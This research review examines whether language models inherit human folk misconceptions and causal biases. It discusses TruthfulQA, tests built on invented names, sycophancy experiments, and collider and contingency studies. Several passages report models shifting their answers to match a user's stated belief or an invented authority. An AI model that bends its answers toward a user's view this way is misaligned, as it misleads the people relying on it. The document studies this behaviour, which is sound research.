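The claim that homeopathic pills cure colds is more like a false rule than a random error, because thousands of people repeat it and a model can predict it from the subject alone. A student who blames scurvy on a lack of vitamin D is making something closer to a random error, since other confused students will name other causes. If Krestnikov's results carry over, training on text would do little by itself to remove the homeopathy mistake, even if it removed most mistakes like the student's.

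Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a fixed substitution such as "Japan" for every "France". The models showed no preference for the original paragraphs. Such substitutions are not much like folk beliefs, but the result makes it less likely that the main finding is specific to algebra.

The most important difference between these errors and real misconceptions is probably frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. So for most popular beliefs, the balance between claims and denials should matter more than how coherent the belief is. Denials could outnumber claims for a famous myth, which attracts a lot of debunking, but a belief that nobody finds interesting enough to debunk may go unopposed.

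False beliefs also tend to conflict with other things a model has read. Homeopathy, for example, is hard to reconcile with ordinary chemistry, because many of its remedies are so diluted that hardly any of the original substance remains. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a false rule's results against another part of mathematics, the correct answer won 71% of comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47%. These figures use the pairwise measure, and Krestnikov did not compute the aggregate share for this test.

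The form of the question probably matters too. When asked what cures a cold, a model might split its probability among false answers such as garlic, vitamin C, whisky and homeopathic pills, so that "nothing does" is the most likely answer even without a majority. When asked whether homeopathic pills cure a cold, it has only one false answer to choose, so the split no longer helps. A model could therefore answer the open question correctly and still get the narrow one wrong.

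Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular myths about psychology were true. Several were causal, such as the claims that stress is the main cause of ulcers and that classical music makes babies more intelligent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. People accepted 51% and 63% in the two sets of human results used for comparison.

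This is good evidence against the simple view that models repeat whatever most people believe. But it doesn't show that a coherent myth loses to the truth when the two are equally common. All 50 claims come from a well-known book that debunks them, and post-training may have taught the models to be cautious about such claims. The correct answer was also always "false", so a model that simply tended to answer "false" would have done well. Koopman and Zuccon say the low figures are hard to explain, partly because most developers don't disclose their training data.

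The same study shows how easily prompts can still elicit the myths. The models could write passages in favour of every myth, although the researchers had to reword the request for eight of them. When the researchers gave the models those passages as background reading, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

### Whether corrections reach the model

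A correction can help in training only if it is in the training text. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked whether training data still contained errors that had been formally corrected. In one public collection of European Union law, 95.5% of the errors that could be checked still appeared in their original form. A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. That collection included almost half of the retracted health and biology papers that Gracia searched for.

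Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about legal passages with serious corrections. More than half of the answers matched neither version. Of the rest, 45% gave the uncorrected version, and only one of all 295 answers was a form of "I don't know." Shown both versions side by side, the models picked the corrected one in 53% of cases, barely better than chance. When each version had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

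These figures need some caution. A single AI model did nearly all the reading and grading, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. Also, few people write about an amended clause in EU law, whereas popular myths attract articles, videos and books that debunk them. The finding about labels seems the most useful here, but those labels were in the prompt, and labels in training text might not work as well.

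Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on how models use labels in training text, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people code names and trained a model on statements about which name belonged to whom. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the other training text, and those with the second never did. They then trained the model on new statements with the same tags. In its later answers, the model relied more on the new statements with the first tag, although nothing in the second round showed which statements were right.

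A model might learn in the same way to discount a website that often contradicts everything else, or claims that follow the words "a common myth is". The effect was small, however, and in one test the model relied even more on statements with a tag it had never seen before, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. When the tag came at the end of a statement, the effect was weaker in one test and absent in another. If that holds for ordinary prose, a model may be less likely to learn to discount a myth from an article that repeats it at length before rejecting it than from one that opens with the warning.

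A model also has to account for the word "not". *Represented but misread* (2026) tested pretrained models on negated statements about which country a city is in. Classifiers could tell from the internal activity of two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, exactly which statements were true. But OLMo 2 made little use of this information in its answers, and Apertus's answers tended to be the wrong way round. Both models seem to have had a general signal for whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. This resembles the effect of co-occurrence that Elazar and colleagues found in older models. Training on example answers, an early step in post-training, fixed the problem in both models.

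## How to test whether a model has inherited a misconception

A model that recommends a homeopathic pill for a cold may have inherited the belief that the pill works. Or it may lack information about colds, reason badly from the information it has, or agree with a user who seems to believe in the pill. Because the answer looks the same in each case, a test has to change something about the question and check whether the model still makes the error.

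### TruthfulQA and inverse scaling

Lin, Hilton and Evans created the best-known test for inherited errors, *TruthfulQA* (2021). They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a popular belief. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. They tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them. More than half of the questions are therefore ones that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, so GPT-3's score can't show how often it makes such errors in ordinary use.

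Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse. A larger model predicts its training text more accurately, so it should make fewer mistakes like GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123. But if the text contains a popular falsehood, the larger model should also repeat that falsehood more often. Researchers call this drop in performance as models grow *inverse scaling*.

The early results fitted the prediction. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a smaller GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models had an unfair advantage because they gave less informative answers, and even "No comment" counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question.

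Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd phrasing explained the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores. These results make imitation a good explanation for the errors, although Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

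The prediction did not hold for later models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested larger models on eleven other tasks that had shown inverse scaling. On six of them, performance fell and then rose as models grew. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports a similar reversal on TruthfulQA. The most capable models now often score highest, and scores seem to rise with size even among models that have had only pretraining. These pretrained models still score well below chat models of similar ability, so post-training probably accounts for much of the improvement.

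Models may still learn popular errors despite the reversal. Larger models may be better at recognising which writers are usually right, or at spotting a question that looks like a myth test. Developers may also have aimed their post-training at TruthfulQA or similar questions, as its creators acknowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve benchmarks, found 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA questions online. Because of the reversal, though, a tester can no longer identify an inherited error by checking whether it gets worse with model size.

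A program can also often find the true answer in the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA without reading the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% this way on the original version. The benchmark's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) still reached 68.9% on that version (guessing gives 50%), using only six features of the answers, such as their length and how often they hedge. The number of negative words mattered most, presumably because the right answer is so often "no". They also released a cleaned set of 476 questions, on which the same method gets 52.2%.

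TruthfulQA is still the standard test of popular falsehoods, according to Namjoo and colleagues. A low score remains a bad sign, but a high one could reflect familiarity with the questions or the style of the answers. It is also limited as a test of causal beliefs, because many of its questions are about law, fiction or conspiracies, and it doesn't record how many people hold each false belief.

### Telling the four sources apart

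Each source of error predicts a different response to some change in the question.

| Source of the error | Change to the question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited misconception | Replace familiar names with invented ones | The model stops favouring the popular wrong answer |
| Missing knowledge | Add the missing fact | The model answers correctly, where before its errors varied |
| Faulty reasoning | Supply all the facts and use invented names | The same error remains |
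| Agreement with the user | Remove or reverse the user's opinion | The answer changes with the opinion |

The test for missing knowledge is the least decisive, because a capable model may also stop repeating an inherited misconception when the prompt contradicts it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a more careful design, with prompts that repeat what a model has learned, add to it, contradict it or are unrelated to it. The unrelated prompts would show whether merely adding text changes the answer.

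Agreement with the user is easier to detect. In their study of psychology myths, Koopman and Zuccon also put "I truly believe" or "I'm very sceptical of" before each myth. Models generally accepted the most myths when the prompt expressed belief and the fewest when it expressed scepticism. If a model accepts a myth when the user expresses no opinion, agreement with the user is unlikely to be the reason.

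A supposed authority can also put pressure on a model. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies. In the counter-intuitive cases where a model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no change, accuracy fell from 70% with a plain question to 41.6% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A tester who included such a sentence in every item would greatly overestimate how many errors the models had inherited.

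Repeated errors are not enough to show that a model has inherited a misconception. In one study, asking each question ten times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so most of the errors were stable. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) show why stability isn't enough in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*. They gave GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models an unpublished physics test, asking each question 30 times.

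A consistent error is evidence against a random slip, but it isn't enough to show that a model has inherited a misconception. On one question, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong answer every time because it misread a drawing, although about 84% of students got the question right. On another, it was wrong 97% of the time because the English translation used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. Replacing that word with "attached" raised its accuracy to 80%. On a third question, letting the model reason before answering raised its accuracy from 7% to 90%. None of these errors looks like a folk belief.

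### What a good test item needs

A test item should start with the correct answer and the evidence for it, such as a review of clinical trials, and someone outside the project should check both. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to 100 of their questions, the researcher disagreed with them on 7, though they suspect that some of these were the researcher's own mistakes. If a model errs on only 10% of the items, disagreement at that rate means that many of its apparent errors could be mistakes in the answer key.

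The folk answer should come from a survey instead of the tester's sense of what people believe. The three people who checked He's classification of policy findings as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive agreed only modestly with one another, which shows how hard it is to judge what people believe. The tester should also settle on the folk answer before seeing the model's responses, or almost any common error could later pass as a folk belief.

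*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) describes a survey that could serve as a template. In it, 2,046 people rated statements from a set of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each statement they rated and whether they thought most others would. The researchers then put the same two questions to 35 language models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

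That pair of answers about a folk belief would suggest that the model has learned about the belief without inheriting it. But a test would need more raters per statement. Each statement had about 23 on average, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

Each item also needs wrong answers that few people believe but that look about as plausible as the folk answer. Otherwise the model might choose the folk answer only because the alternatives are silly. All the wrong answers should match in length, tone and use of negation, and come from the same writers. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark on social reasoning in early childhood, some questions had one wrong answer written by a person and two generated by a model. The human-written answer accounted for 22.1% of the errors, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even spread.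 A test that mixed human-written folk answers with machine-written alternatives might therefore miss an inherited error.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, using 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of how many students chose each option. When Llama and Qwen models made a mistake, they picked the wrong answer that students chose most often 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The range fell to between 39% and 44% when the models scored each answer separately instead of seeing all the options together, so a tester should use one format throughout.

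These results also suggest that a weak form of inverse scaling may remain. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors, and 51.6% of them were the wrong answer that students chose most often. The largest made 435 errors, but 59.3% of them were that answer. Perhaps larger models shed random errors faster than the errors students commonly make, or the questions they still fail have unusually tempting wrong answers.

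#### Asking in more than one way

A model may reject a belief when asked about it directly but still act on it elsewhere, so each test item should come in several forms. The direct form is "Do homeopathic pills shorten colds?" A question with a *false presupposition* takes the belief for granted, as in "How early in a cold should I take a homeopathic pill for it to work?" The Cancer-Myth benchmark uses this form for questions from cancer patients. A third form asks for a decision that depends on the belief without stating it, as in "I have a cold and £10. Should I buy homeopathic pills or throat lozenges?"

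If a model fails only the question with the false presupposition, it probably has the correct information but either doesn't apply it or is agreeing with the user. A tester can tell these two explanations apart by asking another question with a false presupposition, this time one that hardly anyone believes, such as that sleeping with the lights on shortens a cold. A model that accepts this one too is probably agreeing with the user.

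#### Changing the names

Replacing familiar names with invented ones keeps the reasoning the same but stops the model from using most of what it has read about the subject. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as "X1" and "X2" in CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of yes/no causal questions that supply the necessary facts. On questions about what happens if someone intervenes, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Accuracy fell by 21 points for questions about vaccines and 12 for smoking, subjects on which people have strong causal beliefs. It hardly changed for questions that already used made-up words.

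Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. They had to answer immediately with a single word, so the result might be different for models that can reason first. Yu and Zhou report much larger drops on two other benchmarks, but they replaced every noun in those, which could have removed information needed for the answer.

Familiar names helped in this experiment, probably because most of what the models had read about smoking was right. If a model has inherited a folk misconception, familiar names should hurt instead, and removing them should make the model less likely to choose the folk answer. CLadder includes questions whose stated facts lead to a different answer than common sense does, which makes them a useful comparison.

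*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a drink's name would override data about its effects. The drink was called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and the data showed either benefit or harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but judged the drink beneficial every time, so it was also wrong in half the cases. This was a single scenario with older models, but it shows why a tester needs to vary both the names and the facts. If the test had used only HealthPlus with data showing harm, all three models would have wrongly judged the drink beneficial, and the tester could not have known that the name misled only two of them.

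Invented names can look strange enough to affect the answer by themselves. Human answers to the same items would help as a comparison. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) has them for its original causal stories, but it tested only models on the versions with random strings as names.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 200 items, each with a correct answer and three wrong ones, one of which is the folk belief. Each item describes the results of a randomised trial, so the model can answer without outside knowledge. One item might report that 40 of 100 people with colds recovered within four days after taking homeopathic pills, as did 40 of 100 who took nothing, and ask why the first group recovered. The correct answer is that their colds had run their course, and the folk answer is that the pills cured them. A second version of this item uses invented names, with "brellin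 drops" for the pills and "torv fever" for the cold.

| Version | Errors in 200 items | Errors on the folk answer | Expected with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 40 | 30 | 13.3 |
| Invented names | 36 | 12 | 12 |

The expected figures assume that each error is equally likely to fall on any of the three wrong answers, so they are the number of errors divided by three. Under that assumption, 30 or more of the 40 errors would fall on the folk answer in fewer than one in ten million tests. With invented names, errors fall on the matching answer no more often than expected by chance.

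So the model's preference for the folk answer depends on the familiar subject. If the preference came from misreading trial results, it should have appeared for brellin drops too. Missing knowledge would not produce such a strong preference, and the model can't be agreeing with the user because the items contain no user opinion, so inheritance is the best remaining explanation.

The model chose the other two wrong answers 10 times in total, or 5 times each. If it would also have chosen the folk answer 5 times without the belief's popularity, that popularity explains about 25 of the 40 errors. Subtracting 13.3 (a third of the 40 errors) from the 30 folk answers gives only 16.7, but that assumes the model would have made all 40 errors anyway.

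The total number of errors fell only from 40 to 36, although the popular belief caused about 25 errors, because invented names also remove true knowledge that helped the model with other items. The same seems to have happened in Yu and Zhou's experiment. A tester who compared only the accuracy of the two versions, 80% and 82%, would have missed the misconception.

The test with invented names produced only 36 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the folk answer's share of them is wide, from about 20% to 50%. The model could still mildly prefer that answer for some reason unrelated to the subject.

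Tests with invented names also can't rule out an inherited habit of reasoning. A model that treats every recovery after a treatment as a cure would credit the invented brellin drops as readily as homeopathic pills. If most errors had matched the folk answer with both real and invented names, the model might have learned this habit from human writing or might just reason badly. To find out which, testers would need contingency tests, which vary how often the outcome occurs with and without the cause, or collider tests, which involve several causes of one effect.

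#### Why a popular answer may attract errors anyway

Even with this result, the model might have inferred the popular error from true facts instead of copying it from anyone. A model that knew only that germs cause colds and that antibiotics kill germs might conclude that antibiotics cure colds without having read that they do. (Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't kill viruses.) Many people probably make the same inference. Invented names would prevent both this inference and recall.

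Debunking articles and teaching materials could also draw a model toward the popular answer. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) suggests that models learn something about common student errors from educational texts that discuss them. A model might therefore choose a common mistake because that mistake often appeared next to similar questions in its training data. But this learning seems patchy. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), when models simulated students, their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only about 31% to 47% of items.

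### Tracing the error to its source

For open models such as OLMo, a researcher can search the training text for the folk claim and count how often writers assert or deny it. The search has to cover paraphrases. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found that their models did not favour the original wording of causal sentences over paraphrases, which suggests that the models had not memorised the sentences word for word. A model can still inherit a misconception without memorising any one sentence that states it.

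Indirect measures of what a model has read are less reliable than direct ones. One paper used citation counts as a measure of familiarity and found no relation between them and the models' accuracy. The models were right only 39% of the time about a famous study in which fines for late pickup at daycare centres made parents arrive late more often. The paper concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when it conflicts with intuition. That may be right, but citations count academic papers, and a model may have read far more text that assumes fines deter people. Across all the questions with three possible answers, models also did about equally well on obvious cases (68.2%) and counter-intuitive ones (69%), so a conflict with intuition can't be the whole explanation.

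The next step is controlled training, because finding the claim in the training text wouldn't prove that it caused the error. A researcher could take three copies of one model and train the first on passages that give the folk explanation, the second on the same passages with the correct explanation, and the third on unrelated text of the same length. The researcher would then test all three on new questions about the belief and on decisions that depend on it. If only the first copy became more likely to choose the folk answer, the passages it was trained on must have caused the change. Koopman and Zuccon propose a similar study that would train OLMo 2 further on text that supports or refutes psychology myths.

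This would show that such text can cause the error, but the original model might have acquired it some other way. To find out, researchers would have to remove the relevant passages and repeat the original training, which is very expensive for a large model. A small model would be cheaper to retrain but might learn differently. No published study seems to have applied all of these steps to a real folk causal belief, so researchers who call an error inherited are usually inferring this from the error's popularity.

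It is relatively easy to find out whether an error came from pretraining or post-training if the developer has released the model's versions from before and after post-training. If the error appears only in the later version, post-training is the likely source. The earlier version may ramble or continue the question instead of answering it, so the fairest test compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each answer option.

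## Whether models judge evidence with human causal biases

A model may inherit general habits of judgement from people as well as particular beliefs. Researchers have tested models for these habits with tasks psychologists use on people, and the results seem to conflict. Models from 2024 gave high ratings to drugs that did nothing, but most models avoid two mistakes that people often make when an event has two possible causes.

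### Rating a useless drug

Carro and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment in which a participant plays a doctor. They generated 1,000 sets of patient records in which patients were equally likely to recover with or without the treatment. Each set covered 20 to 100 patients and listed who took the treatment and who recovered. They asked the models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100 and to reply only with a number.

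| Model | Average rating (correct answer: 0) | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The researchers take this as evidence that models repeat causal language without understanding it. The models did poorly, but the experiment is too weak to support that conclusion.

The scale only leaves room for errors in one direction, so a model that is unsure and varies its answers will average above 0. So will a model that avoids the ends of a scale, as the researchers acknowledge. The prompt also defined 50 as "quite effective", which is an odd label for a midpoint. The median rating from both Claude and Gemini was 50, which may have meant "can't tell".

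"Can't tell" would often have been a sensible answer. In the one set of records that the paper prints, 13 of 26 treated patients and 3 of 6 untreated patients recovered. The two rates are equal, but with only six untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval for delta P runs from about −0.44 to 0.44. A drug that raised the recovery rate by 30 percentage points could well produce such records. People can also believe in a cause without misreading the data. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes people who reconciled such a belief with data showing no association by assuming an additional mechanism.

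The models rated invented treatments, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn" disorder, no lower than real ones, and perhaps slightly higher. Prior knowledge could justify a high rating for a real drug, since data from 32 patients should not outweigh the existing evidence that paracetamol reduces fever. But neither such knowledge nor inherited beliefs about particular remedies explains the high ratings for invented treatments, since nobody has written about them.

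The experiment also had no human participants, and results from other studies are a poor substitute because the procedures differ. (People's average of about 53 in the headache experiment lies between GPT-4o-Mini's and Claude's.) Nor did it include drugs that helped or harmed patients. If GPT-4o-Mini also gave 75 to a drug that doubled the recovery rate, its ratings would not depend on the records, so the 75 would not show that it inferred a link from them. Or its rating might be the share of treated patients who recovered, regardless of how many untreated patients did, which is close to how people seem to judge. Varying the recovery rate would distinguish these explanations.

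In a 2024 paper, Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 superstitions. A prompt might mention the saying that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, then add two testimonies from believers. In one, the bad luck began before the mirror broke, and in the other, something more ordinary could explain it. When asked how likely bad luck was after breaking a mirror, GPT-4o-Mini averaged 57, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. The researchers again treated 0 as correct, but people who break mirrors have bad luck about as often as anyone else, so the right answer is the usual rate of bad luck. Gemini's average is probably closer to that rate than GPT-4o-Mini's.

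### Headlines about coincidences

Writing a headline is closer to how people use language models. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) gave the same three models 100 abstracts about coincidences, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. They asked the models to act as journalists and write catchy headlines. Three of the researchers sorted the headlines by whether they claimed a cause, claimed a possible cause, mentioned only a correlation or made no claim.

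The researchers later repeated the test with 1,000 abstracts. A definite or possible causal claim appeared in 35.4% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines, 28.9% of Gemini's and 17.5% of Claude's. Asking the models to write as a senior researcher instead of a journalist lowered the figures for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude but slightly raised Gemini's.

So the models were roughly as prone to this error as the press officers in Yu and colleagues' study (22%), but the comparison is loose. The press releases described real research, where a causal reading is often tempting. The abstracts came from a website that collects absurd correlations, such as one between Will Smith's films and Kosovo's electricity generation, which hardly anyone would seriously take as causal. The headline "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" counted as a direct causal claim, but a human editor might have written it as a joke,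 especially when asked for something catchy.

The effect of the user's beliefs is more informative, because the abstracts stayed the same. In a second version of the 100-abstract test, the user wrote that the experiment had uncovered a causal relationship, and all three models produced more causal headlines. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at 17% (presumably percentage points). Claude still wrote fewer causal headlines than the other two had written without the user's claim. The increases come from agreement with the user, so we can infer little from them about how a model would judge the evidence by itself.

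Warnings in abstracts did not reliably reduce causal headlines. When an abstract stated that correlation does not imply causation, GPT-4o-Mini, writing as a journalist, produced 2.4% more causal headlines than when the abstract used causal language. By contrast, about 86% of Claude's headlines were correlational when the abstract contained the warning, compared with 72% when it contained causal language.

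Exaggerated headlines are common in published text, while lists of patients who did and didn't take a pill are rare. If models inherited the illusion of causality from text, it should be at least as strong in headlines as in drug ratings. It seems to have been weaker in headlines, although a percentage of headlines and an average rating are hard to compare. The drug results are therefore more likely to come from the rating format, or from difficulty with the records, than from inheritance.

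### When an event has two possible causes

*Explaining away* means that once an effect is known, evidence for one cause makes another less likely. Suppose a car won't start, and the only possible causes are a flat battery and an empty tank. Each occurs on 10% of mornings, independently of the other, and either one always stops the car from starting. If the tank turns out to be full, the battery must be flat. If the tank is empty, the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10%.

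Now suppose the driver checks the tank before trying to start the car. Whether the tank is empty is independent of whether the battery is flat, so the chance of a flat battery should be 10% whether the tank is full or empty. Someone who thinks an empty tank makes a flat battery more likely commits a *Markov violation* by treating two independent causes as correlated.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, measure both. Let C1 be the flat battery, C2 the empty tank and E the failure to start, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Then

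explaining away = Pr(C1 = 1 | E = 1, C2 = 0) − Pr(C1 = 1 | E = 1, C2 = 1)

Markov violation = |Pr(C1 = 1 | C2 = 1) − Pr(C1 = 1 | C2 = 0)|

For the car, explaining away is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the Markov violation is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. People tend to explain away too little and often commit Markov violations. Researchers describe these violations as "rich get richer" because the presence of one cause raises people's belief in the other.

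The study compared more than 20 models with 48 students who had answered the same questions in an experiment published in 2017. Each question described two independent causes of one effect, a structure called a *collider* because the two arrows in its diagram meet. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. The 11 kinds of question differed in what the reader already knew and what they had to estimate. The stories gave no probabilities, so no single number was correct, but the differences between answers still showed whether a person or model was explaining away.

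Most models explained away more than the students did and treated the causes as independent. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short workshop paper on the same questions, covers 30 models, including versions of GPT-5 with different settings. Of these, 27 explained away to some degree, and 24 did so more than people, whose score was only 0.09. Eight models committed Markov violations when they had to answer immediately. OpenAI's o3 committed none and showed what Dettki calls perfect explaining away.

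*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models and found that the older ones did worse. When the effect was present, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro took evidence for one cause as making the other more likely, which is the opposite of explaining away. They also committed larger Markov violations than people. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than people did. This suggests that the associative habit, which models might have picked up from human writing, faded as models improved.

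Prior beliefs about each subject also influenced the four older models' answers more than people's. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each set of answers to estimate how strong each cause seemed. The two causes differed in strength by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for every language model. The prompts gave no reason to think that one cause was stronger, so the difference probably came from what the models' training text said about economics, weather and sociology. An inherited belief could affect a model's reasoning in the same way, even when the user has specified what to assume. In the larger study, though, no model's answers differed clearly between the three subjects.

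#### Causes that nobody mentioned

A car can also fail to start because of a faulty starter motor, and people seem to allow for such possibilities more than models do. Dettki, Wu and Rehder estimated this by fitting each set of answers to a formula known as *noisy-OR*:

Pr(E = 1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

Here m1 and m2 are the strengths of the two causes, or the chance that each would produce the effect by itself, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces it. Subtracting b from the average of m1 and m2 gives a score from −1 to 1. A high score means that a person or model treats the stated causes as sufficient and nearly complete. Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1.

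This difference may account for part of the human "bias". In the first version of the car example, b was 0. Suppose instead that other faults stop the car on 10% of mornings. If the tank is full, the chance of a flat battery is no longer 100%, but

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%.

If the tank is empty, the probability of the other cause is still 10%, so explaining away falls from 0.90 to 0.43, even though the driver reasons perfectly in both cases. People who assume that a story leaves things out *should* explain away less.

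This can't justify all of these biases. Dettki, Lake and colleagues cite analyses which found that people often explain away less than they should. An independent fault in the starter motor also gives no reason to link the battery and the tank. People might link them for another reason, such as thinking that a careless owner neglects both, but the stories presented the two causes as independent.

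The prompts didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so neither approach was wrong. But the models' approach may be riskier in practice, where lists of causes are rarely complete. If a user says a rash must come from a new soap or a new medicine, and then rules out the soap, a model that reasons this way could be far too confident that the medicine caused it.

The results held up fairly well when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts with random ten-character strings, added irrelevant sentences, or did both. Irrelevant text caused more Markov violations, but still fewer than people commit with the original stories, the only version people were given. Step-by-step reasoning made many models more consistent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any condition. Good performance on random strings suggests that the models weren't simply recalling facts about urbanisation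 or religion. They may have learned the general rule from the many textbooks that teach it.

### How strong a cause seems

Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024), in *Chain Versus Common Cause*, found a more human-like pattern in a different kind of judgement. They asked 323 people how likely one event was to lead to another, such as loan defaults leading to inflation. Some people read that high interest rates led to defaults, which led to inflation (a chain). Others read that defaults led separately to inflation and to something else (a common cause), and a third group read only that defaults led to inflation.

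The answer should be the same in all three cases, because the extra event gives no information about how strongly defaults affect inflation. But people gave higher ratings in the chain case, perhaps because a middle step looks like a mechanism. The researchers then gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. The table shows the differences in points on a 100-point scale.

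| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain minus common cause | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Chain minus single link | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Common cause minus single link | No detectable difference | 9.8 |

Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people don't learn this bias only by acting in the world, since models trained on text have a similar one. A close match would be good evidence that language can pass on a pattern of judgement, but this match is weak. People favoured the chain over both alternatives, while the models mostly favoured any story with a third event. The human result is also uncertain. Both comparisons with the chain were statistically significant, but the Bayes factors were 0.71 and 0.86. Values below 1 favour no difference, though these do so only slightly.

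The similarity also depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, GPT-4 always gives its most likely answer, and its ratings for the chain and the common cause were identical. The models resembled people most at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9. However, the researchers measured the distance between two sets of 100 answers, and that distance grows with randomness even when there is no real difference. Two sets of 100 random numbers between 0 and 100 would typically be about 4 points apart on this measure. Some of the apparent bias at high temperatures may therefore be noise, although the higher average for chains suggests a small effect remains.

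### Working out a cause from cases

These studies test different skills. In a collider question, the model is told what causes what and has to work out what follows, while in a contingency question it is given a list of cases and has to decide whether there is a cause at all. Keshmirian and colleagues' task is in between, because the model is told the causal links but not how strong they are. The results fit the idea that models are good at applying a stated causal rule and worse at finding the rule or judging its strength.

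The models' ages could also explain much of the difference. The drug ratings come only from 2024 models, which had to answer without reasoning first, while the collider studies include o3 and GPT-5. A fairer test would ask newer models to infer a cause from cases.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used a game in which a machine switches on when certain objects, called "nexioms", are on it. Depending on the rule, the machine needs either any one nexiom or all of them. With four objects and two rules, there are 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations. Players put objects on the machine, see whether it switches on, and stop when they think they know the answer. The table shows how often they identified both the nexioms and the rule.

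| Player | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| People (51 per rule) | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

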